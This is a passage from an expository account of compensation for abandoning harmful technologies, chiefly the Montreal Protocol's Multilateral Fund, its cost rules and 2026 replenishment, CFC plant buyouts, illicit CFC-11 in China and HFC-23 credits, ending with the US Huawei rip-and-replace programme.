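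Members had also agreed to restrict trade with nonmembers. They had to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers in 1990, and later rules would restrict CFC exports to those countries and imports from them of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A small country with no chemical plant of its own stood to lose its supply. The threat was weakest against the two countries that mattered most, China and India, because they could make their own CFCs and had huge home markets. Their manufacturers would still have lost many export customers.

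### The London bargain

By 1990 the main members wanted to abolish CFCs instead of halving them, which made the absence of China and India more serious. Developing countries asked for a new fund with new money. The George H. W. Bush administration at first refused, arguing that the World Bank and existing aid were enough. It also worried about setting a precedent for climate change, where the bill could be much larger. Allied governments, members of Congress and parts of American industry objected, and the administration changed its position in June, shortly before ministers met in London.

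The amended treaty obliges developed countries to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries' compliance, on top of existing aid. The word "agreed" means that a country cannot simply submit its costs for payment. The article that sets out this obligation also states that the arrangement does not prejudge what governments may do about other environmental problems, which addressed the American worry about precedent.

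Some developing countries, India above all, wanted their duty to comply to depend on payment. As a compromise, the treaty recognises that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" finance and the transfer of technology. A country that has done what it can, but still cannot comply because the help is inadequate, may notify the treaty's secretariat. The members must then decide at a meeting what to do, and until they do, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country over the failure.

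The conditions on aid in the Nunn–Lugar programme protected only the payer, whereas the London text also protects the recipients, who can cite missing money as a reason for missing a deadline. Both sides therefore kept something they could withhold, while Ukraine had nothing left to withhold once the last train carrying its warheads had gone.

The governments set a budget of $160 million for 1991–1993. They could raise it by up to $80 million, to $240 million, if more countries joined, and they chiefly had China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Multilateral Fund still lists $160 million for its first three years, while the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) gives an initial capitalisation of $240 million.

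The extra $80 million was in effect a side payment to China and India, which donors would owe only if the two countries joined. It also meant that existing claimants would not have to share a fixed budget with two very large newcomers. But the sum was small for the task, since it increased the budget by only half. China and India must have expected more to follow, and the budget for the next three years did rise to $510 million.

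It is hard to say how much the money mattered compared with the trade restrictions. The two countries stayed out while the treaty had trade restrictions but no fund, and joined soon after the money was offered, which suggests that payment was decisive. But a new deadline for abolishing CFCs had made the chemicals a worse long-term investment, and each new member closed another export market to countries outside the treaty. The timing also fits Barrett's argument that payment made the trade threat legitimate.

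### Who decides, and who carries out the work

An Executive Committee of seven developed countries and seven Article 5 countries rules on claims. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other. At the World Bank, by contrast, votes depend largely on how much capital a country has put in. Donors accepted less control over their money than they were used to, but recipients helped set the rules the committee uses to cut their claims.

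Contributions follow the scale that UN members use to share the UN's costs. This removes part of the free-riding problem, because the donors need only agree on a total and the formula divides it. They can still keep the total low, and no court can make a government pay its share.

The UN's development, environment and industrial development agencies and the World Bank carry out most projects. Some donor governments also run projects directly. At one meeting in mid-2026, the committee approved 43 projects in 22 countries for the industrial agency, UNIDO, at a cost of $14 million, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. That averages about $326,000 each, so most grants are tiny compared with the cost of a missile plant in Siberia. The agencies also receive support costs for their work, which gives them a reason to propose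 more projects. The Fund's secretariat reviews their proposals.

Every three years the treaty's members decide how much to put into the Fund, a step they call replenishment. Before they do, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of mostly volunteer experts, estimates what Article 5 countries will need in order to comply.

### What the grace periods save and what they cost

Developed countries gave up most uses of CFCs by 1996, and Article 5 countries had until 2010. In the years between, manufacturers in rich countries paid to develop the substitutes, test them and fix their faults. By the time many developing countries had to switch, they could buy equipment that worked. A grace period therefore lowers the incremental cost donors must cover, but it also allows several more years of damage.

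The same pattern continues with the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Many manufacturers moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which harm the ozone layer less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Article 5 countries must end almost all use of HCFCs by 2030. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs. Most Article 5 countries must cut HFCs by 10 percent from a baseline by 2029 and by 30 percent by 2035. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states need only freeze HFCs by 2028 and cut them by 10 percent by 2032.

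Delay also gives countries a perverse incentive to consume more HFCs before the limits apply. The baseline for the first group depends partly on a country's HFC consumption in 2020–2022, so countries that consumed more in those years got a higher limit. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), production and consumption in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023, just after the baseline years ended. Governments were also preparing import quotas at the time, which could explain the fall equally well.

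The Kigali decision sets cut-off dates to deter factory owners from building new lines just to collect compensation. The Fund does not pay to convert capacity installed after the start of 2020 in the first group of countries, or after the start of 2024 in the second. The rule works because a line's installation date is fairly easy to check.

The role of the trade restrictions has changed since 1990, because almost no country remains outside the original treaty, which now has 198 members. The treaty's later amendments have their own trade provisions. Members have also begun to use trade restrictions against a fellow member. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with them, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes as the first suspension of its kind.

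### From a factory's bill to a grant

A claim starts with the cost of what a factory must buy to stop using the chemical. Reviewers then remove anything that does not count as an incremental cost under UNEP's list, such as new capacity. They add extra running costs for a limited period, because a substitute may be more expensive, and subtract any savings over the same period.

Two further limits have little to do with the factory's real costs. First, the Fund exists to help developing countries, so it does not pay for the share of a conversion that belongs to shareholders from developed ones. Second, each industry has its own cost-effectiveness ceiling, measured in dollars per kilogram of chemical eliminated.

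The example below and all its figures, including the ceiling, are invented. A factory uses 50,000 kilograms of CFCs a year to make refrigerators, and investors from a developed country own a fifth of the factory.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New machines, safety systems and training | $1,200,000 |
| Less capacity the factory did not have before | –$150,000 |
| Less a machine already due for replacement | –$100,000 |
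| Plus one year of dearer compressors | +$60,000 |
| Less one year of savings on cheaper chemicals | –$110,000 |
| **Incremental cost** ($18 per kilogram) | **$900,000** |
| Limit under a ceiling of $14 per kilogram | $700,000 |
| Less 20% for foreign ownership | –$140,000 |
| **Grant** | **$560,000** |

The grant covers less than half of the original bill. Some of the gap is no loss to the company, which gets a bigger factory and a machine it was going to buy anyway. But even by the reviewers' reckoning, the company is $340,000 worse off than if it could keep using CFCs, so by the participation constraint it should refuse.

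The company accepts the grant because its government has agreed to end the supply of CFCs, so it cannot keep using them and would otherwise have to convert at its own expense. A grant ceiling below full cost works only alongside a ban or a quota. The ceiling also means that the treaty's promise to cover "all agreed incremental costs" was between governments, and that a particular factory may well get less.

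A drawback of ceilings is that consultants who know the limit can write claims to match it. Estimates from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel give some indication of how often this happens. The panel put the cost of phasing out HCFC consumption in 2027–2029 at $549 million using the ceilings in the committee's guidelines, and at $428 million using the average cost of past conversions. Past claims therefore seem to have averaged well below the maximum, so the reviewers or the market were holding prices down.

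The ownership rule is harder to apply to many manufacturers at once. The panel cut its estimates for manufacturers by 15 percent to allow for foreign ownership. When Bahrain asked about this in July 2026, the panel answered that the figure was a reasonable assumption carried over from earlier work. A flat deduction may be adequate for a budget, but applying the rule to an individual factory requires checking who owns it.

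A price per kilogram also suits large users better than small ones. A ventilation system for a flammable gas costs a small workshop almost as much as it costs a big factory, and the workshop has far fewer kilograms to spread the cost over. The committee therefore allows higher ceilings for small firms. Countries with low consumption have the same problem. Cuba and several Pacific and Caribbean islands told the July meeting that they must still train technicians and customs officers and run a licensing system however little they import. Up to 2025 the Fund had approved $350 million for low-consumption countries and $3.7 billion for the rest.

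Some replacements save their owners more than they cost. An efficient new air conditioner lowers electricity bills for years, so a full grant would pay for a purchase that already benefits the owner financially. In 2025 the committee approved the first preparatory money for projects under a $40 million revolving fund, which will offer loans at low or zero interest for equipment of this kind. As borrowers repay, the fund can lend the money again. Loans help only when the obstacle is the upfront cost, which is often the case for efficient cooling equipment.

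### From single factories to national plans

In its early years the Fund mostly paid to convert factories one at a time. Each conversion was easy to check, since an inspector could see the old equipment destroyed and the new equipment running. But other companies could then buy the CFCs that the factory no longer bought, perhaps at a lower price. Thousands of repair shops also topped up old refrigerators with CFCs, and nobody could write a separate project for each shop.

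From the late 1990s the committee moved towards agreements that covered a whole industry or country. The government accepts a limit on national consumption for each year, and the committee fixes the total grant in advance and pays it in instalments. Before paying each new instalment, the committee asks for verification that the country stayed within its limit. The government has some freedom in how to spend the money, so it can look for the cheapest reductions. Often a regulation can achieve these at very little cost to the Fund. For example, Zawya reports that Nigeria's plan for HFCs includes a national ban by 2030 on making equipment that uses them.

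A fixed total also limits repeated demands. Once a country has an agreement to end HCFC use completely, it has no remaining consumption to claim money for. It may ask the committee to change the annual targets, but the money stays the same.

The final instalment, due in the last year of the plan, should be 10 percent of the funding for refrigeration repair and maintenance. That sum alone gives little leverage over a government, but the Montreal Protocol has had an unplanned advantage because another agreement has always followed. A country that cheated on CFCs risked its funding for HCFCs, and one that cheats on HCFCs now would risk its funding for HFCs. Donors also needed the recipients' votes for each new set of controls. Each side would have the least reason to keep its commitments in a final round, which neither has reached yet.

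By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage plans for HFCs in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total, or about $1.9 million per country. Some plans go further than the treaty requires. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), a review of the year, lists Egypt's targets as a 15 percent reduction by 2029 and 22 percent by 2030, and Lebanon's as 15 percent by 2029 and 40 percent by 2032. Either modest grants can secure ambitious targets, or the treaty's early targets are not very demanding.

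Payment by national results depends heavily on the accuracy of national statistics. An auditor can compare import licences with customs records, but smuggled gas appears in neither. The members had a chance to improve these checks in November 2026, but they could not agree on whether the treaty's secretariat should prepare detailed reports on illegal trade that covered online markets, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

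### How much of the phase-out the Fund caused

By the end of 2025 governments had pledged a total of $5.14 billion to the Fund. The committee had approved $4.49 billion of spending, and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion. In return, by the Fund's count, Article 5 countries had eliminated 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by each chemical's harm to the ozone layer. That is roughly $7.65 paid out per weighted kilogram.

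This is only a rough average. The spending includes money for HFCs, which don't count as ozone-depleting at all. The tonnage adds production to consumption, so if the Fund paid one company to stop making a kilogram of CFCs and another to stop using it, the total may include the same kilogram twice. (The Fund has separate contracts for closing chemical plants and destroying a waste gas.)

The Fund's estimate of its cost per tonne of avoided carbon dioxide equivalent depends on the larger of two totals. The estimate is seven cents, which would make the Fund one of the best bargains in environmental policy. The web page with this estimate gives avoided emissions as 2.2 billion tonnes in one place and 51.1 billion in another, for nearly the same years. The smaller figure probably counts the chemicals that countries used in a single baseline year, while the larger one adds up the emissions avoided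 in each year since. Using the larger figure to measure the Fund's effect also assumes that, without the Fund, Article 5 countries would have gone on using the old chemicals.

Some factories would surely have stopped using CFCs without grants. Developed countries phased them out without grants, and once their manufacturers had switched, refrigerators and compressors that used the old chemicals became harder to sell and to find parts for. Trade restrictions also pushed exporters to switch, and chemical companies with patents on the substitutes wanted the old products off the market. A factory in Thailand or Mexico that supplied foreign customers might well have converted by 2010 at its own expense.

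The Fund has supported practically every Article 5 country, so it is almost impossible to separate these causes in the usual way, by comparing countries that received money with similar countries that did not. Comparing companies within a country is more promising, since foreign-owned factories receive less. But those factories also have richer parent companies and easier access to new technology, so they would tend to convert sooner for other reasons.

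Present-day projects raise the same question on a small scale. UNIDO reports that companies in Brazil are using their own money to convert whole product lines, beyond what the Fund paid for. Its director for the programme takes this as proof that the projects set off further investment. It could equally mean that the technology was already worth buying and that the companies would have converted the first lines without the Fund's money. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know what similar companies outside the project were doing.

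The Fund's arrangements for monitoring and evaluating projects were not very strong until recently. The committee adopted a policy that clearly separates the two only in 2025. Monitoring stays with the secretariat, which also reviews the projects, and a dedicated officer now leads evaluation with more independence.

The Fund's money probably made the most difference in two ways. In 1990 it helped bring in two countries that could have undone the treaty. It also pays for a small ozone office in each government and for training customs officers and technicians. Without these grants, many poor countries would have had no official responsible for licensing or reporting imports, and treaty obligations tend to lapse when nobody is in charge of them. For large exporting manufacturers, the grants more likely brought forward a change that was already coming.

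### Unspent money and the replenishment of 2026

In 2023 the members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026, by far the largest in the Fund's history. Nearly half of it was money left over from earlier years. The table gives some of the budgets since 1994, in millions of dollars. The figures up to 2026 come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, and the last row comes from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

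| Years | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

Spending lagged behind the new budget. In 2025 the committee approved 286 projects for $138.2 million, less than half of an equal annual share of the $965 million. HCFC projects received $57.8 million of this, HFC projects $52.6 million, and other work the rest.

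The panel nonetheless estimated in May 2026 that Article 5 countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Much of that range reflects the timing of payments rather than uncertainty about cost. The panel had estimated the cost of HFC reductions over nine years and offered two ways to divide it among three budgets. Moving payments from the first budget to the second lowered the estimate for 2027–2029 by about $270 million. The panel also assumed that all 19 Article 5 countries that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment would do so by 2029. When Japan questioned this, the panel conceded that the assumption was optimistic.

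Donors criticized the estimate at a meeting in Bangkok in July. Australia and the United States said that the last budget had far exceeded what Article 5 countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates had led to a large rollover. The United States accused the panel of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that their needs were growing and that the budget should match the panel's findings.

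The dispute centred on the meaning of incremental cost. The panel had measured reductions from each country's baseline, as instructed. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted it to measure them from actual consumption. A country's HFC baseline can be far from its actual consumption because it includes 65 percent of the country's HCFC baseline, to leave room for companies still switching from HCFCs to HFCs. China and India, for example, already make much less HFC than their coming limits allow, so the panel itself budgeted nothing for cutting their production before 2030 except the cost of preparing plans.

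On a strict definition the donors are right, since a country already below its limit does not have to spend anything to comply. But demand for air conditioning is rising quickly in hot countries, and a company that builds an HFC production line this year will in ten years want compensation for it or resist giving it up. The cut-off date lets the Fund refuse the compensation, but it does not stop the company from resisting. Paying early might be cheaper overall, though an expected future cost is much harder to audit than an existing machine.

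By November the panel had lowered its range slightly, to $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. Few people seem to have expected that much. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended only a sum comparable to the previous $965 million, as KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported from the talks.

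The members met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 and agreed on $695 million. Donors will contribute $360 million, and the other $335 million is unspent money. The new contributions are the lowest in any replenishment since 1994, even before allowing for inflation, and the total is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate. The Ozone Secretariat called the package "adequate", but according to EcoPortal, many delegates thought it did not reflect what the next three years would require.

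Either view could be right. If the committee kept approving projects at the 2025 rate, it would need only about $415 million over three years. But 2025 may be a poor guide, because most HFC plans are only beginning and the 2030 HCFC deadline falls just after the budget ends. If claims exceed the budget, Article 5 countries can still use the clause they won in London and give notice that they cannot comply because the promised help has not come.

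## Paying chemical producers to close plants and destroy waste gas

A company that makes CFCs loses its product when it gives them up, while a refrigerator factory can go on making refrigerators. The Multilateral Fund therefore had to buy producers out, which required a different kind of contract. There were far fewer producers than companies that used CFCs. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen 2015) counts nine Article 5 countries and thirteen others with CFC plants in 1986.

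On the other hand, each owner had more to lose, and restarting was not difficult because CFCs are fairly simple to make, even in small volumes. The business was also growing, because production moved to developing countries during their grace period. By 1997 China was the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, making about 95,800 tonnes a year, according to the World Bank (2014).

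### Pricing a closure

The Fund approved $275 million to end CFC production in five Article 5 countries by 2010, of which China and India received $232 million. Seidel and colleagues explain that the price started from the cost of retiring a plant early or leaving it idle. Reviewers then considered the cost of dismantling the machinery, how much of its capacity the plant had used, and whether the owner could make other chemicals there. They also considered foreign ownership and exports to developed countries.

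A hypothetical example shows how compensation for lost profits can be calculated. A plant earns $3 million a year from CFCs and agrees to cut its output by a tenth of the original level each year for ten years. It loses $300,000 in the first year, $600,000 in the second and the full $3 million in the tenth, for a total of $16.5 million. If the site can earn $5 million from another chemical over the same period, and dismantling costs $1 million, the compensation is $12.5 million. The owner has a reason to understate the expected earnings from the other chemical, because a lower estimate raises the payment.

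| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for ending CFC production | $150 million, approved in 1999 | $82 million, approved in 2000 |
| Payment period | 10 years | 10 years |
| Treaty deadline | 2010 | 2010 |
| Production ended | 1 July 2007 | 1 August 2008 |

China dealt with inflated claims partly by making companies compete. Under the World Bank project that included CFC production, eligible companies bid each year, and the lowest bids per kilogram won contracts. An owner who exaggerated his losses risked losing the contract to a lower bidder. Competition works less well for the last few plants, which have no rivals left, but by then a legal ban is close and their bargaining position is weak. The Bank paid on performance, so a company that missed its target could lose payments it had not yet received. Verifiers also certified that old equipment had been dismantled. The closure plan covered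 every CFC plant in the country and, as edie reported, also paid to train local environmental officials.

India's grant compensated companies for keeping within yearly production ceilings that the government had agreed with the Fund's Executive Committee, according to ACHR News' *India to get $82 million to phase out cfc's* (2000). Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) adds that the money paid for technical assistance. The project document, the World Bank's *India* (2001), covers production quotas and independent audits. The Government of India's *The Ozone Depleting Substances (Regulation And Control) Rules, 2000* (2000) legally required anyone who had taken the Fund's money to limit production, so a company that exceeded its ceiling broke the law and presumably also put its later payments at risk.

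China finished two and a half years early and India, according to Garima's review of its record under the treaty, about 17 months early. One possible reason is that the last years of production were worth little to the owners, who could no longer expand or sell to much of the world. The price may also have been generous. China's project included a separate plan to accelerate the phase-out, so the Fund may have paid for part of its early finish.

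The owners received compensation for lost profits, but it is less clear what their workers got. Seidel and colleagues do not include wages or retraining in their list of cost factors. A dismissed worker's share would have depended on the government and the employer.

Russia could not get money from the Fund because the treaty counted it as a developed country. Donor governments set up a separate initiative, run by the World Bank, to pay Russian producers to close. The donors had no treaty obligation to pay, so the initiative was closer to Nunn–Lugar than to the Fund.

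The closures also needed an exception for pharmaceutical-grade CFCs, which are used in inhalers. In 2009 the treaty's members asked the Executive Committee to consider letting China and India make them. The committee changed its agreements with both countries the following year (UNEP, *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, 2010). The exception was probably sensible, but it shows how hard it is to write a permanent ban before every user has a replacement.

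### Paying for the same plant twice

A company that stopped making CFCs could often use the same plant to make HCFCs, which the treaty would later ban as well, so the Fund risked paying to close the same site twice. Its agreement with India therefore ruled out any further money for closing CFC plants that had switched to HCFCs, even if the treaty changed.

In 2007 the treaty's members brought forward the deadline for phasing out HCFCs and told the Executive Committee to revise its rules on second conversions. Eight years later the committee still had not agreed whether plants that had converted with the Fund's help could claim funding again. Producers had some basis for their complaint, since the members had moved the deadline. But if each new deadline brings a new payment, owners have less reason to choose a replacement that will last.

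In the meantime, the committee went ahead with China. In 2013 it agreed to pay up to $385 million to end HCFC production there by 2030, and China also promised to retire its unused capacity, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). Without that promise, an idle plant could have replaced one that the Fund had paid to close.

A chemical that replaces a harmful one may later be restricted too. China spent $17 million of its funding for phasing out CFCs on a plant to make 5,000 tonnes a year of HFC-134a, a replacement refrigerant. The Chinese company had its own patents. Indian producers tried to license a foreign process but rejected the terms they were offered, which were a very high fee, a minority stake in a joint venture or limits on their exports. Funding the Chinese plant to replace CFCs was reasonable at the time, but the Kigali Amendment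 now restricts HFC-134a.

### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was the main gas for blowing bubbles into insulating foam. Old foam leaks it for decades, so its concentration in the air should fall slowly but steadily once production ends. In 2018 scientists from the American atmospheric agency NOAA and several universities reported in *Nature* that this decline had slowed by about half (summarised in Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). Emissions since 2013 were about 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year above the earlier level, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. This suggested new production, probably in East Asia.

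The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought samples from Chinese foam companies and had them tested. It found CFC-11 in a ready-mixed ingredient for rigid polyurethane foam, and estimated that China had emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of it a year from 2012 to 2017. The estimate came from a small undercover investigation, but it fell within the range that the atmospheric scientists had calculated independently. In 2019 another team used measurements from monitoring stations downwind of China to trace over half of the unexplained emissions to eastern China. The rest were hard to locate because there were few stations elsewhere.

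China's first response was defensive. At a treaty meeting in July 2018 its delegation condemned the campaigners' "baseless accusations" and said that checks on nine of the 19 companies they had named had found no sign of CFC-11. By November, after a national inspection campaign, it admitted to an "extremely weak" monitoring system. China's own account, UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes three illegal production sites:

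- one behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning, with 145 tonnes of raw material and no production records
- one in a disused part of a machinery company in Henan, with 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11
- one in an idle workshop of a Henan resin company, with another 13 tonnes

Officials destroyed the equipment and the chemicals. They inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and 656 in 2019. In the first campaign, they fined six foam companies a total of 1.4 million yuan. Producers of a legal refrigerant offered informers up to 500,000 yuan, more than twice the average fine. China raised the penalties substantially in 2024.

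The three sites together held about 43 tonnes of CFC-11, a tiny fraction of the extra emissions. They must have sold more before the raids, but they are unlikely to have supplied the whole market. UN Environment said at the time that there was good reason to think the problem extended beyond the cases uncovered. Yang reports that emissions dropped sharply after the crackdown, soon enough to avoid any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. A 2021 study in *Nature* confirmed the decline in eastern China. Foam made with the illegal CFC-11 will keep leaking it for a long time.

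### Why the buyout did not prevent it

By then about 50 companies made all of China's legal ozone-depleting chemicals, under quotas and frequent inspection. The illegal sites that officials found were small, hidden and outside this system, and they do not look like compensated plants that had secretly reopened. As far as anyone has shown, the owners who took the money honored their contracts. But the contracts bound only those owners, and CFC-11 is easy enough to make that someone else could produce it behind a seafood business.

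The buyers were foam manufacturers, many of them small. China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and from 2013 it restricted HCFC-141b, the gas that most foam makers had switched to. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* cites manufacturers who told the New York Times that they had gone back to CFC-11 because HCFC-141b was scarce and expensive. The Fund contributed to this shift when it approved $73 million for China in November 2012, partly to reduce the use of HCFC-141b in foam. The grant helped some companies switch to better gases, but the restrictions also raised the price of HCFC-141b for those that had not yet switched, which created a market for CFC-11, the chemical that an earlier rollback had removed.

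A buyout needs to be followed by checks on people who were never part of it. China now concentrates on monitoring carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Sixteen companies produced it as a by-product in 2019, and the government sent inspectors to all of them and ordered continuous electronic monitoring. Monitoring 16 chemical companies is much cheaper than testing every foam workshop, and it works whether the illegal producer has made CFC-11 before or is new to it.

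The Fund also had some leverage, because China still expected years of HCFC payments. Its Executive Committee asked China for progress reports, and Japan warned that it might struggle to keep up its contributions if production continued in countries the Fund was paying. But scientists and campaigners outside the treaty had discovered the problem. The members have since put $400,000 towards assessing sites for new monitoring stations.

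### Carbon credits for a waste gas

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. It warms the climate about 12,500 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to IndiaSpend's *India's New Hydrofluorocarbon Target = Eliminating 1/6th of India's Coal-Powered CO2 Emissions*. Burning it costs a plant very little. In the 2000s the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty, let producers in developing countries earn a carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they avoided emitting. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits and counted them towards their own targets. ChinaCSR describes two Chinese chemical companies that arranged to sell their credits through a World Bank facility.

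Suppose a credit sells for $10 and burning a tonne of HFC-23 costs $5,000. Both figures are invented, but they give a fair idea of the gap between what the credits are worth and what burning the gas costs. Burning one tonne earns 12,500 credits, worth $125,000, so the owner makes a profit of $120,000. The table applies these figures to a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year.

| HFC-23 formed per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 | HFC-23 burned | Credit sales | Cost of burning | Profit |
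|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | 200 tonnes | $25 million | $1 million | $24 million |
| 3 tonnes | 300 tonnes | $37.5 million | $1.5 million | $36 million |

Reducing the waste from three tonnes to two would cost the company $12 million a year. The owner also gains by making more HCFC-22 than customers want, because at the higher waste rate each tonne earns $3,600 in profit from credits on top of its sale price.

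If the plant burns all the extra HFC-23, none of it reaches the air. But the additional 100 tonnes in the second row earn 1.25 million credits, which let the buyers emit 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that they would otherwise have had to avoid. Destroying the extra gas doesn't offset these emissions, because the plant made the gas only to destroy it.

Yang says that producers deliberately made HFC-23 to earn credits, citing Lambert Schneider's 2011 evaluation of the projects. Schneider found that some plants generated less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits for it, which suggests that they could have run more cleanly all along. This is stronger evidence than high output alone, which could have resulted from growing demand for refrigerants.

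### Paying for closure and paying by the tonne

Paying by quantity creates a bad incentive when the recipient can increase the quantity. The Chinese closure contracts also set a price per kilogram, but the Fund based its payment for a CFC closure on existing capacity and past use, and fixed the total in advance. A company therefore could not earn more by making more CFCs afterwards. HFC-23 credits depended on how much waste gas a plant produced that year, so a plant could earn more by producing more of it.

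The two schemes also set prices differently. Bidding pushed the Chinese payments down towards what closure cost the owner. Carbon credits sell at the market price, which depends largely on the cost of cutting emissions in power stations and factories elsewhere. In the example, buyers pay $37.5 million for work that costs $1.5 million. A fund that paid only the incremental cost could have had the same gas burned for a twenty-fifth of the price, without giving anyone a reason to make more of it.

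A one-off payment gives the owner no further reason to cooperate once the money has arrived, and it does nothing to stop new producers from entering the market, as the CFC-11 episode showed. Paying for each tonne of gas destroyed at least gives the owner a strong reason to keep the burner running and measure what goes into it.

### From credits to an obligation

The European Union, a leading buyer, eventually stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market. This removed the incentive to make extra gas, but plants could then release the gas they had been paid to burn unless they were required to destroy it. India ordered its producers to do so on 13 October 2016, while governments were negotiating the Kigali Amendment. Analysts told The Hindu that the order was an easy step and would not burden Indian industry. The amendment then made controlling HFC-23 a treaty obligation.

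The Fund now helps pay the cost of meeting this duty, and had approved four HFC-23 control projects by the end of 2024. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel included projects in Argentina, Mexico and India in its estimate for 2027–2029. On a strict view of incremental cost, the Fund should have little left to pay for in India, because the country had already ordered its companies to destroy the gas and the analysts had expected this to be cheap.

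Closing HCFC plants also stops them from producing the waste gas. When China closed five HCFC producers with the Fund's support, HFC-23 emissions stopped at two of them, according to Down To Earth's *China announces major cuts in industrial production of ozone depleting substances*.

Plants elsewhere still generate the gas, and the figures for how much escapes are doubtful. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), Argentina, China, India and Mexico reported generating 2,919 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024. China reported releasing 938 tonnes, and the other three reported releasing none. The agency finds the zeros surprising because studies have measured appreciable leaks even from plants with the best equipment. It wants the Fund to ask how these countries made their estimates.

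## Compensating companies at home: Huawei equipment and German power plants

A phone company or power plant owner must comply when its own government orders it to give up a technology, whereas China and India could stay out of the Montreal Protocol until someone offered to pay them. The United States and Germany nonetheless promised companies billions for removing equipment that still worked. Some of these companies could not have afforded to comply otherwise, and others could sue. The lowest payment that a company able to sue would accept depended on what a court might award as well as on what the technology earned.

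### Small carriers and Chinese equipment

Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, sold cheap network equipment to small American carriers, many of them rural. American officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy on networks or disrupt them. The Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025) traces the reimbursement programme to a law of March 2020. The law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to list equipment that threatened national security and to reimburse carriers for replacing it. At first only carriers with 2 million customers or fewer were eligible. That December, Congress raised the limit to 10 million and provided $1.9 billion, giving the smaller carriers priority if money ran short.

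The programme, usually called "rip and replace", pays for removing and disposing of the old equipment and installing a substitute. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) explains that reviewers judge whether a cost is reasonable by considering whether carriers usually incur it when changing suppliers, how it compares with the alternatives, and whether the new equipment does much the same job as the old. The last test guards against upgrades at public expense, but none of the three takes account of the old equipment's age. An American carrier with worn-out Huawei radios could apparently get replacements free, whereas the Multilateral Fund would have subtracted the cost of a machine already due for replacement.

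Carriers based their cost estimates on a catalogue of standard prices or supplied their own figures with evidence. They then submit invoices, which the accounting firm Ernst & Young and FCC staff check against the catalogue before releasing money. By 29 May 2026 the reviewers had received 57,743 claims and approved $1.49 billion. The FCC puts improper payments at less than 0.1 percent. Careful checking can also delay the work. *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan 2026) reports that Eltopia, a rural carrier, complained that a late reimbursement was blocking a shipment of Ericsson equipment.

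Checking what happens to the old equipment is harder. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a Utah broadband company paid $11,000 to settle the probe and admitted it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its Huawei gear. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for another recipient, Stealth Communications, which had refused to let inspectors into two of its premises. These sums are tiny compared with the average project cost of roughly $40 million. The more serious threat is that the FCC can demand all its money back and bar a carrier from other subsidies.

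### Five billion dollars of claims and $1.9 billion to pay them

The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, $3.08 billion more than it had. In 2022 it therefore offered to pay each of the smaller carriers roughly 40 percent of that carrier's approved costs.

Covering 40 percent of a carrier's replacement costs solves less than 40 percent of the problem. Suppose a carrier with 50 towers needs $10 million to replace its Huawei equipment and receives $4 million. It can convert perhaps 20 towers, but the other 30 still run on Huawei equipment, so the security risk remains and the carrier has two systems to maintain. It may do better to wait for Congress to provide more money. Many carriers did start work, but the FCC's first report to Congress, in January 2023, already named lack of money as the main obstacle to finishing.

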